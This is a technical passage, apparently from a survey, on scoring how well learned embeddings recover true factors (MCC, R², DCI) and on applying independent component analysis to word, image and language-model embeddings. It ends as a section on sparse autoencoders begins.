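*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) shows that an encoder can have a high R² and a much lower MCC. Its experiment used contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar embeddings to paired inputs and dissimilar ones to unrelated inputs. The inputs were rendered images of an object with ten known factors, including position, rotation and colour. Two encoders were trained on the same pairs and differed only in whether their output had to stay inside a box. The encoder with the box had an R² of 96.7% and an MCC of 98.3%, while the one without it had an R² of 96.4% and an MCC of 54.9%. Without the box, rotating the embedding did not change the training loss, so the encoder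 recovered the factors but did not give each one its own coordinate.

That study also scored the raw observations from its simulations, without an encoder, and got an R² of 62–68% and an MCC of about 47%. An R² of 60% on such data would therefore not be evidence that an encoder had learned anything.

### DCI

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) proposes three scores that share one procedure. The procedure trains a probe to predict each factor from all the recovered coordinates, then records how important each coordinate is for predicting each factor. For a linear probe, the importance is the absolute value of the coordinate's weight, with all variables rescaled to variance 1.

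Disentanglement measures whether each coordinate matters for only one factor. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of coordinate i's total importance that belongs to factor j, with K factors in all. Then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log_K pᵢⱼ,

which is 1 minus the entropy of the shares. The overall score D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each coordinate's total importance. With two factors and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so Dᵢ is about 0.53. With equal shares the entropy is 1 and Dᵢ is 0.

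Completeness, C, uses the same formula in the other direction to measure whether each factor depends on only one coordinate. Informativeness, I, measures how accurately the probe predicts the factors. Eastwood and Williams reported it as an error, but later work subtracts the error from 1, so 1 is best. If the coordinates are s + t and t − s, informativeness is perfect, but disentanglement and completeness are both 0.

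The disentanglement score Dᵢ can be high for a coordinate that mixes factors and low for one that contains a single factor. In the running example, a linear probe recovers sentiment as h₁ − 0.75h₂ and tense as 1.25h₂. After rescaling, h₁ has importance 1.17 for sentiment and 0 for tense, so its Dᵢ is 1, even though h₁ = s + 0.6t mixes the two factors. The coordinate h₂ = 0.8t contains only tense, but the probe also uses it to subtract tense from h₁. Its importances are therefore 0.6 for sentiment and 1 for tense, and its Dᵢ is 0.05. The probe's weights are reading directions, so Dᵢ measures how many factors a coordinate helps to read, not how many factors change it. Overall D is about 0.45, while the MCC for the same coordinates is 0.93.

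The score also depends on the number of factors. A coordinate with 90% of its importance on one factor scores 0.53 if there are two factors in total, and 0.76 if there are ten and the remaining 10% is spread evenly over the other nine. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to using entropy at all. It argues that a score should be high whenever a coordinate reflects one factor well and the rest equally poorly, and gives an example that meets this criterion but scores only 0.6.

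A DCI score means little unless the probe is known, because the choice of probe can matter as much as the choice of method. Eastwood and Williams compared methods on images of a teapot with varying pose and colour. With a sparse linear probe, β-VAE scored 0.66 for disentanglement and InfoGAN, a method based on an adversarially trained image generator, scored 0.75. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, β-VAE scored 0.90 and InfoGAN 0.91.

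A perfect score is easier to interpret than an intermediate one. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) proves two results for the case with as many coordinates as factors. If all variables have variance 1, D = C = I = 1 with a linear probe implies recovery up to order and sign. With an invertible nonlinear probe, it implies recovery up to order and a separate nonlinear change in each coordinate, as long as an importance of zero means that the probe ignores the coordinate. Some common importance measures fail this condition because a coordinate can help on some inputs and hurt on others, so that its effects average to zero.

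The explicitness score, E, measures how complex a probe must be to extract the factors. E is 1 if, among probes of increasing capacity, the simplest already reaches the lowest error. If the simplest probe is linear, an informativeness score I = 1 together with E = 1 implies that the embedding recovers the factors up to an invertible linear map. On a set of images with seven factors, an autoencoder with seven coordinates had I = 0.92 and E = 0.71, and one with 500 coordinates had I = 1.0 and E = 0.93. A larger embedding can make the factors easier to extract without its coordinates being better aligned with them.

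### How correlated factors raise MCC

Suppose that a method returns the coordinates

ẑ₁ = z₁ + 0.5z₂ and ẑ₂ = 0.5z₁ + z₂,

where both factors have variance 1 and correlation ρ. The correlation of each coordinate with its matching factor is

(1 + 0.5ρ) / √(1.25 + ρ),

and this is also the MCC. With uncorrelated factors it is 1/√1.25 = 0.894. At ρ = 0.9 it is 1.45/√2.15 = 0.989. The coordinates are the same mixtures in both cases, and adding 1 to z₂ still adds 0.5 to ẑ₁. MCC rises because z₂ has become similar to z₁, so replacing part of one with the other hardly changes the coordinate's values. Joshi and colleagues derive this dependence for general mixtures. In the example, MCC is lowest at ρ = −0.5, where it is 0.866, and approaches 1 as ρ approaches either 1 or −1.

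A linear probe gives importances in the ratio 2 to 1 at every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, so D stays at 0.08. R² correctly stays at 1, since a linear map recovers both factors.

When the mixing is linear and the experimenter knows the mixing matrix, the Amari distance avoids the problem. It measures how far P, the product of the estimated unmixing matrix and the true mixing matrix, is from a matrix with one nonzero entry in each row and column. Each row and each column contributes the sum of its absolute entries divided by its largest absolute entry, minus 1. The distance is the total of these contributions, which is 0 for perfect recovery. In the example, P has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), so each row and column contributes 0.5 and the distance is 2, whatever the correlation.

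*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) reports this distance and two versions of MCC. The domains are subsets of the data with different distributions. One version computes MCC on the pooled data from all domains, and the other computes it within each domain and averages the results. The averaged version removes the correlation that arises when several factors shift together between domains, but not the correlation within a domain.

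*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang et al., 2025) introduces T-MEX, a score for causally related factors, which are usually correlated. For every coordinate and factor, a statistical test checks whether the coordinate still depends on the factor when all other factors are held fixed. T-MEX is the number of results that differ from those the guarantee predicts, so lower is better. In the example, ẑ₁ still depends on z₂ when z₁ is fixed, and ẑ₂ still depends on z₁ when z₂ is fixed. With enough data, T-MEX is therefore 2 out of a possible 4 at any correlation short of ±1. Because each test has a yes-or-no outcome, a slight dependence on a second factor can count as much as an equal mixture of the two when the sample is large. Near ρ = 1, the factors rarely change separately, so the test needs far more data to detect the dependence.

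### Four stress tests

Joshi and colleagues classify test situations by how the factors relate to each other and how the coordinates relate to the factors. Factors may be independent, correlated, or tied together by exact laws, as in their resistor example. The effective dimension is the number of factors minus the number of independent constraints. The resistor has four factors and two such constraints, so its effective dimension is 2, and a method that returns only temperature and current loses no information.

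Coordinates may be rescaled copies of the factors (such as twice the temperature), nonlinear copies, or linear mixtures. There may be fewer or more coordinates than factors. Extra coordinates can repeat a factor, mix several factors, or split one factor between them, as the sine and cosine of an angle do. Random numbers unrelated to the factors serve as a control.

Joshi and colleagues did not train any encoders. They sampled the factors and computed the coordinates by formula, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples, so that every misleading result comes from the score and not from poor training. A good score should pass four tests:

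- it should not change when only the correlation between factors changes;
- it should fall when information about a factor is missing, but not when the missing factor is redundant;
- it should not change when extra coordinates are added without changing how well the factors are identified;
- it should be near 0 for random coordinates.

None of the scores passed all four tests. In the correlation test, linear mixtures had MCC scores of up to 0.97, close to those for perfect recovery. Disentanglement scores fell to nearly 0 with even moderate mixing, which makes a readable mixture hard to tell from a useless encoder. Correlation did not change whether R² indicated linear recovery.

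When factors were dropped, MCC stayed at 1.0 even with only one of ten independent factors left, because it averages over matched pairs only. R² fell roughly in proportion to the share of factors kept. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI's disentanglement and completeness scores both approach 1 if the remaining factors are perfectly recovered, so disentanglement can be perfect with nine of ten factors lost. A lost factor has no importance for any coordinate and drops out of the weighted average, so only the informativeness score falls.

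In their description of the experiment, however, disentanglement declines steadily as factors disappear, possibly because many implementations rescale the importances to sum to 1 for each factor. A probe that finds nothing then still spreads a total importance of 1 across the coordinates, which makes them look mixed. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) accounts for lost factors by multiplying disentanglement by the rank of the importance matrix divided by the number of factors. With one coordinate for ten factors, this would reduce a perfect score to 0.1.

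Removing a redundant factor should not lower the scores. When the removed factor was the cube of another, R² and disentanglement stayed near 1, but every score penalised the removal of a factor that depended on two others, as voltage does. A redundant factor can lower disentanglement even when all factors are present and perfectly copied, because a flexible probe can, for example, predict resistance from the temperature coordinate.

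Extra coordinates made some scores too low and others too high. When each factor was recoverable from its own group of coordinates, disentanglement stayed near 1, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per factor to 0.65 with ten, because it matches each factor to only one coordinate. When the coordinates were linear mixtures of the factors, disentanglement rose from 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten, although the coordinates were as mixed as before. A likely explanation is that a few of the many random mixtures happen to lie close to single factors, and the probe relies on those. Joshi and colleagues' overview lists R² as unaffected by extra coordinates, but in their own experiment it fell sharply when the coordinates were nonlinear functions of the factors.

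With random coordinates, R² stayed near 0 because an accidental fit does not carry over to new samples, but MCC reached 0.83 when there were half as many coordinates as samples. Matching selects the largest accidental correlations, and the expected maximum among m coordinates and n samples is about √(2 ln m / n). Joshi and colleagues conclude that MCC is unreliable when m/n exceeds 0.1, but the expected maximum does not depend on that ratio alone. At a ratio of 0.5, it is 0.48 for 10 coordinates and 20 samples but only 0.11 for 500 coordinates and 1,000 samples, so the value of 0.83 must come from very small samples. A language model with 4,096 coordinates, tested on 300 sentences, would have a chance level of about 0.24. Their other recommendation, to score a random set of coordinates of the same size and report the result next to the real one, is safer.

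These tests show that the scores can fail and why, but not how often they fail in practice. Trained encoders may not resemble the constructed ones, and the tests exclude discrete factors, such as past versus present tense.

### When the true factors are unknown

All the scores above require the true factors. For an ordinary trained model, a second training run can serve as the reference instead. *ICE-BeeM* does this on photographs and handwritten digits, computing MCC between pairs of runs with different random initialisations. It fits the pairing, or the best linear map, on half of the test data and scores the other half, so that accidental matches do not raise the result.

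Low agreement between two runs means that at least one has failed to recover the factors up to order and scale, since two successful runs would agree. High agreement is evidence only of statistical identifiability, since every run may return the same mixtures of the factors.

Labels allow a partial check. If people have labelled the tense of some sentences, one can test whether a single coordinate tracks tense, as many studies of sparse autoencoders do. The test covers only labelled factors, so a coordinate that tracks tense perfectly on the test sentences may also respond to an unlabelled property, unless those sentences vary that property independently of tense.

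### Which scores support which claims

| Claim | Suitable score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read every factor | R² on new samples | The list of factors is complete |
| Each coordinate is a rescaled copy of one factor | Pearson MCC, with R² to catch missing factors | As many coordinates as factors, little correlation between factors, a random baseline |
| Each coordinate follows one factor on a distorted scale | Spearman MCC, or D, C and I together with a nonlinear probe | The same, and no redundant factors |
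| No factor is missing | R² or informativeness, separately for each factor | Redundant factors can look missing |
| Training gives reproducible coordinates | MCC between runs | Supports no claim about the true factors |

If the factors are correlated and the claim is about single axes, the experimenter can sometimes avoid the problem by testing on samples in which the factors vary independently. In the example with 0.5z₂, this brings MCC back to 0.894 for the same mixture. This check also assumes that a trained encoder behaves the same way on combinations of factors that were rare in its training data, which may not be true.

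How strong a claim of recovery needs to be depends on its use. Yao and colleagues note that an analyst who only wants to adjust for a group of confounders (common causes of the variables under study) can use coordinates that mix them, as long as the mixture is invertible. Estimating the average effect of a factor requires the factor on its own scale, so even a perfect Spearman MCC is not enough. Changing one property of a model's output depends on how the rest of the network processes the changed embedding, which none of these scores measures.

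## Independent component analysis of trained embeddings

No method can undo an arbitrary nonlinear mixture of factors from the data alone, but the embeddings of a trained network are an easier case. Under fairly mild conditions, two networks that make the same predictions have embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear map. Independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for separating mixed signals, can then look for a linear map that gives each factor its own axis. It works if the factors are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are no more factors than dimensions.

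### What training to predict already fixes

Many networks, including language models and image classifiers, end by computing

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the embedding at the last layer, and g(y) is a vector that the network stores for each output, such as a token or an image class. As noted earlier, multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix A and every output vector by its inverse transpose changes no prediction. In symbols,

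(A f(x))·(A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)ᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g(y) = f(x)·g(y).

For instance, suppose a network has the running example's embedding h = (s + 0.6t, 0.8t) and three tokens with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A positive sentence in the past tense has h = (1.6, 0.8), so the tokens score 0, 1.6 and 0.8. A second network with the embedding (s, t) and the token vectors (0, 0), (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8) gives the same scores for this sentence and every other one. The two networks therefore make identical predictions, although only the second network's coordinates are disentangled.

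Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the embeddings of a large family of such models are identifiable up to a linear map. The argument is short. Suppose that two networks, with embeddings f and f′, give the same probabilities for every input. Pick one output y₀ as a reference. The log of the ratio p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)), since the denominators cancel, and it must be the same in both networks. If the embedding has d dimensions, pick d further outputs and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second network to get L′. Then

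Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

If L and L′ are both invertible, f(x) equals a fixed invertible matrix times f′(x), and the matrix is the same for every input. (If the network also adds a constant to each output's score, the embeddings may differ by a constant shift too.)

Two conditions are enough for the linear guarantee. The networks must agree exactly on all inputs, and in each network the differences between output vectors must span the whole embedding space. A language model can easily meet the second condition because it usually has many more tokens than dimensions. A classifier with two classes and a two-dimensional embedding cannot, because its single difference vector fixes only one number per input and leaves the other dimension free. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) states the general problem that one can append any function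 of the input to an embedding without changing the predictions, as long as the last layer ignores it. Every output vector then has a zero in the new position, so the differences cannot span the space. According to Nelson and colleagues, *All or None* (2024) extends the linear guarantee to a subspace of the embeddings, which makes it possible to compare networks with different numbers of dimensions.

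The requirement of exact agreement is harder to meet because real networks train on finite data and stop before they reach the optimum. Roeder and colleagues found that embeddings from separate runs came closer to being linear maps of each other as the networks and data sets grew. But Nelson and colleagues cite work by Nielsen and others showing that a small Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' next-token predictions does not guarantee that their embeddings are close.

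### From agreement between networks to the true factors

These results concern only agreement between networks, and both networks could mix the factors nonlinearly. Linking embeddings to the true factors requires an assumption about how the data arise. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, make one for classifiers. Each class c has a vector v_c of length 1. The factor values of an input from that class form a vector z, also of length 1, with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This distribution is roughly a Gaussian wrapped onto a sphere and centred on v_c, and a larger κ makes the class more compact. An unknown one-to-one function turns z into the input x.

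If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the probability of class c given x proportional to exp(κ v_c·z). This has the same form as the network's output, with z as the embedding and κ v_c as the class vectors. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct class, which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. The argument about two networks then applies, with the true process as the second network. If the differences between the class vectors span the space, the embedding is a linear map of z.

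Reizinger and colleagues first prove the theorem for DIET, a training method that treats every training image as its own class, and then for ordinary labels. They conclude that it holds for almost any classification task, as long as the data fit the assumed process.

They tested this in three settings. In simulations that followed the assumptions, with five factors and 100 classes, a linear map recovered the factors from the classifier's embedding with an R² of 99.8%. R² fell to 82.1% with 20 factors, and to 65.5% with five factors but much more compact classes (κ = 50 instead of 10). Each simulation used about a thousand samples, which may explain part of the drop, but practical embeddings have hundreds of dimensions.

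The next test used image sets with known factors from DisLib, the benchmark of Locatello and colleagues. Each network learned to name one category, such as an object's shape, and a linear readout then estimated other factors from the network's 512-dimensional embedding. On 3D Shapes, the correlation between true and estimated object size was 0.21 for a readout from the raw pixels and 0.99 for one from a convolutional network's embedding. The correlation rose only from 0.44 to 0.71 for one position coordinate in photographs of a robot arm. On dSprites, a readout from the raw pixels already reached a correlation of 0.92 for position.

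The theorem does not really explain these results. Where an object's position is independent of its shape, a perfect shape classifier could discard position, yet the trained networks kept it. Either the network's design or its training probably preserved it. A comparison with untrained networks would help show which, but the benchmark table compares the trained networks only with raw pixels.

The third test did include untrained networks. It used ImageNet-X, a set of photographs that people have marked for properties such as unusual brightness or texture. Linear readouts from two standard ImageNet classifiers recovered most of these properties significantly more often than chance (50%). For some properties, such as whether an image is darker, untrained networks or raw pixels also did well. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that the marked properties are probably not the true factors of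 the images. All three tests measure only linear recovery, so they give no evidence that any single coordinate follows one factor.

### Are embeddings sums of factor vectors?

ICA requires more than linear readability. It assumes that the embedding is a sum in which each factor contributes its value times a fixed writing direction. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) tested a looser version, in which each value of a factor has its own vector and the embedding is the sum of one such vector per factor. The vectors for red, green and blue, for example, need not lie on one line.

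Uselis and colleagues also prove that some networks must have this structure. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no factors and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on a subset of the possible combinations. Suppose the readouts classify every combination correctly, including those left out of training, and give the same probabilities whichever suitable subset they were trained on. Then the embeddings are exact sums of factor vectors, and the change in the embedding when one factor switches value is perpendicular to the change when any other factor does. Requiring identical probabilities is a strong assumption, which they describe as an idealisation.

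To see how close real networks come, they tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three sets of images with known factors. They estimated the vector for each factor value by averaging the centred embeddings of all images with that value. After rescaling the embeddings and restricting them to the directions that linear readouts use, they measured the share of the variance that sums of these vectors explained. The share was 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with a higher share were also better at recognising properties in combinations that their readouts had not seen.

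So roughly half of the variation in the part of the embedding that describes the factors does not follow the additive model, and ICA can at best recover the other half. The direction vectors do come close to the predicted geometry. Vectors for different factors had an average similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. But even the ordered and continuous factors often took up more than one dimension, sometimes as many as four, so a factor may need several axes.

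### How ICA finds the axes

In the running example, let s and t be independent, each taking the values 1 and −1 with equal probability. The embedding h = (s + 0.6t, 0.8t) then takes four values, (1.6, 0.8), (0.4, −0.8), (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8), which form the corners of a parallelogram. ICA receives only these points as input.

1. **Centring.** Subtract the mean embedding from every embedding. Here the mean is already zero.
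2. **Whitening.** Find the principal directions, use them as axes, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. The principal directions found earlier for this embedding, with variances 1.6 and 0.4, give z₁ = (2h₁ + h₂)/√8 and z₂ = (2h₂ − h₁)/√2. The new coordinates have variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
3. **Rotation.** Among all rotations of the whitened coordinates, choose the one whose coordinates are least Gaussian.

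In terms of the factors, the whitened coordinates are z₁ = (s + t)/√2 and z₂ = (t − s)/√2. Whitening has turned the parallelogram into a square standing on one corner, and only a 45-degree rotation is still needed to recover s and t.

Whitening cannot supply this rotation because it uses only means, variances and correlations. Whitened data has the identity matrix I as its covariance matrix, and any rotation R leaves this unchanged because R I Rᵀ = I. But z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated without being independent, since z₂ is either √2 or −√2 when z₁ is 0, and is 0 otherwise. ICA uses this kind of dependence, which correlations miss, to determine how far to rotate.

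The search for the least Gaussian direction relies on the central limit theorem, according to which a sum of independent variables tends to look more like a Gaussian than its parts do. Excess kurtosis is one way to measure the difference. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 it is K(y) = E[y⁴] − 3, which is 0 for a Gaussian. A direction at angle θ from the sentiment axis gives the coordinate y = s·cos θ + t·sin θ, and for independent factors

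K(y) = cos⁴θ · K(s) + sin⁴θ · K(t).

Both factors here have K = −2, so K(y) is −2 when θ is 0 or 90 degrees, where y is a single factor, and −1 at 45 degrees, where y mixes the factors equally.

The formula also explains why at most one factor may be Gaussian. If only tense is Gaussian, K(t) is 0 and K(y) is cos⁴θ · K(s), which is still furthest from zero at θ = 0. ICA therefore finds sentiment, and tense lies along the perpendicular direction. If both are Gaussian, K(y) is 0 at every angle, and no amount of data can determine the rotation. When several factors are Gaussian, ICA can still find the others, but the Gaussian ones stay mixed with each other.

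Excess kurtosis is 0 for Gaussian variables, but also for some others, such as a yes-or-no property that about 21% of inputs have. Common implementations such as FastICA can therefore use other measures of non-Gaussianity. Rare properties are the easiest to find: a property that 1% of inputs have has an excess kurtosis of about 95. This makes ICA well suited to language, because most words are unrelated to any given topic, such as cars.

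In the example, the rotation gives s = h₁ − 0.75h₂ and t = 1.25h₂. ICA finds these reading directions from the embeddings alone, and they match the ones derived from known writing directions in the introductory example. Inverting the matrix of reading directions gives the writing directions. The embeddings do not determine the order, signs or scale of the coordinates, and ICA sets the scale by giving each coordinate variance 1.

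ICA also removes the ambiguity that training leaves in the choice of basis. If two networks' embeddings are related by an invertible linear map, whitening both sets reduces the map to a rotation or reflection, and searching for the least Gaussian directions then finds the same axes in both.

### Word and image embeddings

In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied FastICA to 300-dimensional word vectors and named each axis after the word with the highest value on it. One axis had "dishes", "meat" and "noodles" near the top, and another had "cars", "car" and "ferrari". The word "ferrari" also had a high value on the axis named after "italian", so its vector is roughly the sum of a cars component and an Italian one. Similarly, "kurosawa" combined a film component with a Japanese one.

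One way to test whether axes in general have clear meanings is to take the top five words on an axis, add an unrelated word, and measure how clearly it stands out. For example, "hamster" should be easy to spot among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os". ICA scored highest on this test at 1.57, followed by varimax, an older rotation method from factor analysis, at 1.26, and two forms of whitening at 1.13 and 1.04. ICA also did best on analogies and word similarity when each word's vector was reduced to its few largest coordinates.

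To test whether the axes depend on the language, they then ran ICA separately on word vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, using 50,000 words from each. They paired the axes whose values correlated most strongly across translations of the same words. Many axes matched well, including ones for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Principal components matched much less clearly. The ICA axes of the English word vectors also resembled those from five image networks and from BERT, a language model that computes a separate embedding for each occurrence of a word.

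The pictures somewhat overstate this agreement because they include only the 100 best-matching axes and the top five words on each. A translation test on the whole vocabulary gives a less favourable result. The test uses the aligned vectors to find each English word's translation in Spanish, French, German, Italian or Russian. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent for the original vectors, and for the same vectors after a random linear distortion of each language.

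| Alignment method | Original vectors | After random distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map fitted to translation pairs | 84.72 | 55.28 |
| Rotation fitted to translation pairs | 84.95 | 18.72 |
| ICA | 19.48 | 18.60 |
| Principal components | 0.92 | 0.64 |

ICA's score barely changes when the vectors are distorted, as the theory predicts. It is comparable to only one supervised method, the rotation, and only on distorted vectors, although Yamagiwa and colleagues describe it as comparable to the supervised methods. On the original vectors, ICA finds fewer than a quarter as many translations as a fitted map. The languages therefore share many ICA axes but far from all of their structure.

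ICA reached 43.27% on a second set of word vectors, which other researchers had already aligned across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues think the alignment probably explains this score. But ICA gives the same result before and after a linear map, so the alignment could not have helped if it was linear. Differences in the text used to train the two sets are a more plausible cause.

Several later studies tested whether the axes are stable and meaningful:

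- Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, note that the earlier work had not verified the consistency of the axes. They ran ICA several times on each language and clustered the results to find axes that recur, then used statistical tests to match these axes across languages.
- Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, compared GloVe word vectors with embeddings from BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. More than 100 axes had a common meaning in all five. GloVe had 300 axes in total, so a large part had no counterpart of this kind.
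- Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave the test with the unrelated word to people and to language models. They conclude that most ICA axes represent a feature of word meaning, and that users can combine features to search for words that have all of them.

The 2024 study of cosine similarity also shows that few axes matter for a given word. The cosine similarity of two words is the sum, over all axes, of the products of their coordinates after scaling each vector to length 1. For "ultraviolet" and "light" it is 0.485, of which the axis named after "spectrum" contributes 0.296. Only three of the 300 axes, "spectrum", "chemistry" and "space", had values for "ultraviolet" that chance could not easily explain.

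These tests mainly use the words with the highest values on each axis. An axis with "cars" and "ferrari" at the top may still vary slightly with other properties, such as price, among the many words with middling values. Changing one coordinate and observing the effect on a model's output would test more directly whether the axis isolates one factor.

### Inner layers and masked autoencoders

The linear guarantee covers only the last layer, because its proof needs the embedding to enter the scores through a dot product. Inner layers matter for steering, and their embeddings pass through further nonlinear layers before they reach the output. Nelson and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for them. They split the network at the chosen layer into an encoder, which computes the embedding, and a decoder, which turns it into the output. They assume that every training run ends with the same function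 from input to output, and that the decoder changes small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The embeddings from any two runs then agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift, with an error of at most

c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

where c and Δ do not depend on the network.

When L = 0, the decoder preserves distances, so the distances between embeddings must match those between outputs, which are the same in all runs. The embeddings from two runs can therefore differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. The guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so a tenfold increase in distortion roughly triples the permitted error.

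Nelson and colleagues tested this on small autoencoders for handwritten digits, where they could control how much the decoder distorted distances. The mismatch between runs fell as the decoder came closer to preserving distances. They admit that the assumption is difficult to check for large networks, but defend it on the grounds that common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

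They also prove that whitening and ICA can remove the remaining rotation, so that runs agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates. The error grows by an amount that depends on the embeddings' covariance and the measure of non-Gaussianity. In practice, ICA removed only part of the rotation. It reduced the mismatch between the two copies of Pythia-160M from 0.219 to 0.202 without comparing the copies while fitting its axes. The best rotation fitted to both copies reduced the mismatch to 0.150, so ICA closed 25% of the gap. It closed 40% for two image classifiers and, in the best case, 59% for a pair of masked autoencoders (networks trained to fill in hidden parts of an image).

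To match the true factors, the factors must also be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the network must reconstruct its input perfectly. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a white square on a black background. Moving the square a small distance changes the same number of pixels wherever it starts, so the process preserves distances along the position factor. If the square's size also varies, distances are preserved only approximately.

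To test recovery of the true factors, they trained plain autoencoders on four image benchmarks, varied only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and applied ICA to the coordinates. They scored the results for modularity (whether each coordinate follows only one factor), explicitness (whether the coordinates contain all the information about the factors) and compactness (whether each factor appears in only one coordinate). The averages over the four benchmarks were:

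| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

β-TCVAE is a variant of β-VAE that penalises dependence between the coordinates. ICA gave the plain autoencoder the highest modularity, though the two variational methods were better at keeping each factor in one coordinate. The gain also varied a great deal. On 3D Shapes modularity rose from 0.34 to 0.79, but on photographs of a robot arm it rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, and β-TCVAE scored 0.51 there. The scores for the variational methods come from an earlier paper, and the selection of models used the true factors. The table therefore shows what each method can achieve at best, and a user without labels should expect less.

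The most practical test used microscope images of cells. Laboratories alter a gene and photograph the cells to look for an effect, but the images also differ between laboratories, microscopes and batches. Nelson and colleagues trained a classifier on embeddings from OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for such images, to tell cells with a particular altered gene from unaltered ones. They trained it on 80% of the plates that held the cells and tested it on the rest, so that it could not rely on features specific to individual plates.

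The experiment compared four versions of the embeddings: the original, a whitened version, the whitened version rotated by ICA, and the whitened version rotated at random. The random rotation is a good control because it contains the same information as the ICA rotation and differs only in its axes. The classifier consisted of decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time and so benefit from well-chosen axes.

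The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one. For the gene MTOR it was 0.663 with the original embeddings, 0.690 after whitening, 0.705 with ICA and 0.679 with a random rotation. Across all six genes, ICA scored 0.004 to 0.025 higher than whitening alone and 0.023 to 0.043 higher than a random rotation. ICA also concentrated the information about the altered genes in fewer coordinates, though whitening alone achieved most of this. The experiment is good evidence that ICA axes are better than arbitrary ones on real data, but it cannot show that each axis matches one biological factor, since nobody knows the true factors.

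### Too many factors, or dependent ones

ICA returns only as many axes as the embedding has dimensions, a limit that Yamagiwa and colleagues note for their word vectors. When there are more factors than dimensions, some factors have to share axes. For example, three independent factors f₁, f₂ and f₃ with equal variance can be written in a plane along directions 120 degrees apart. The embeddings then already have the same variance in every direction, so whitening only rescales them, and ICA must return two perpendicular axes. An axis along the first direction gives f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, and the perpendicular one gives a multiple of f₂ − f₃. No other pair of perpendicular axes isolates a factor either. Sparse autoencoders use dictionaries larger than the embedding for this reason.

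The independence assumption causes trouble even with few factors. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, and they stay so under any rotation. If sentiment and tense have a correlation of 0.5, therefore, no rotation can return both of them exactly. The pair of uncorrelated coordinates that comes closest, when both factors have variance 1, is

y₁ = 1.12s − 0.30t and y₂ = 1.12t − 0.30s.

The coordinates y₁ and y₂ each have a correlation of 0.97 with their factors, sentiment and tense. Although the mean correlation coefficient is therefore close to its maximum of 1, adding 1 to y₁ while holding y₂ fixed raises sentiment by 0.97 and tense by 0.26. ICA may also return a worse pair, because it looks for the least Gaussian directions rather than those closest to the factors.

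Real factors often depend on each other. The word vectors in the 2024 study by Yamagiwa and colleagues have separate axes for biology and virology, although a text about viruses is usually also about biology. ICA returns a full set of axes whether or not independent ones exist. A user can check for failure by testing whether the coordinates are still dependent, since a linear mixture of independent factors always has a rotation that makes the coordinates independent.

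The axes also depend on the texts used to fit them, because correlations between factors differ from one collection to another. In holiday reviews, for example, people may describe good trips in the past tense and complain in the present while still at the hotel. ICA fitted to such reviews would mix sentiment and tense. It could return s and t separately from the same network if it were fitted to a collection in which every combination of sentiment and tense is equally common.

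## Sparse autoencoders: more factors than dimensions

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) avoid ICA's limit of one axis per dimension, because their dictionaries can hold many more vectors than the embedding has dimensions. However, they assume that most factors are absent from any one input.

### How sparsity replaces a rotation

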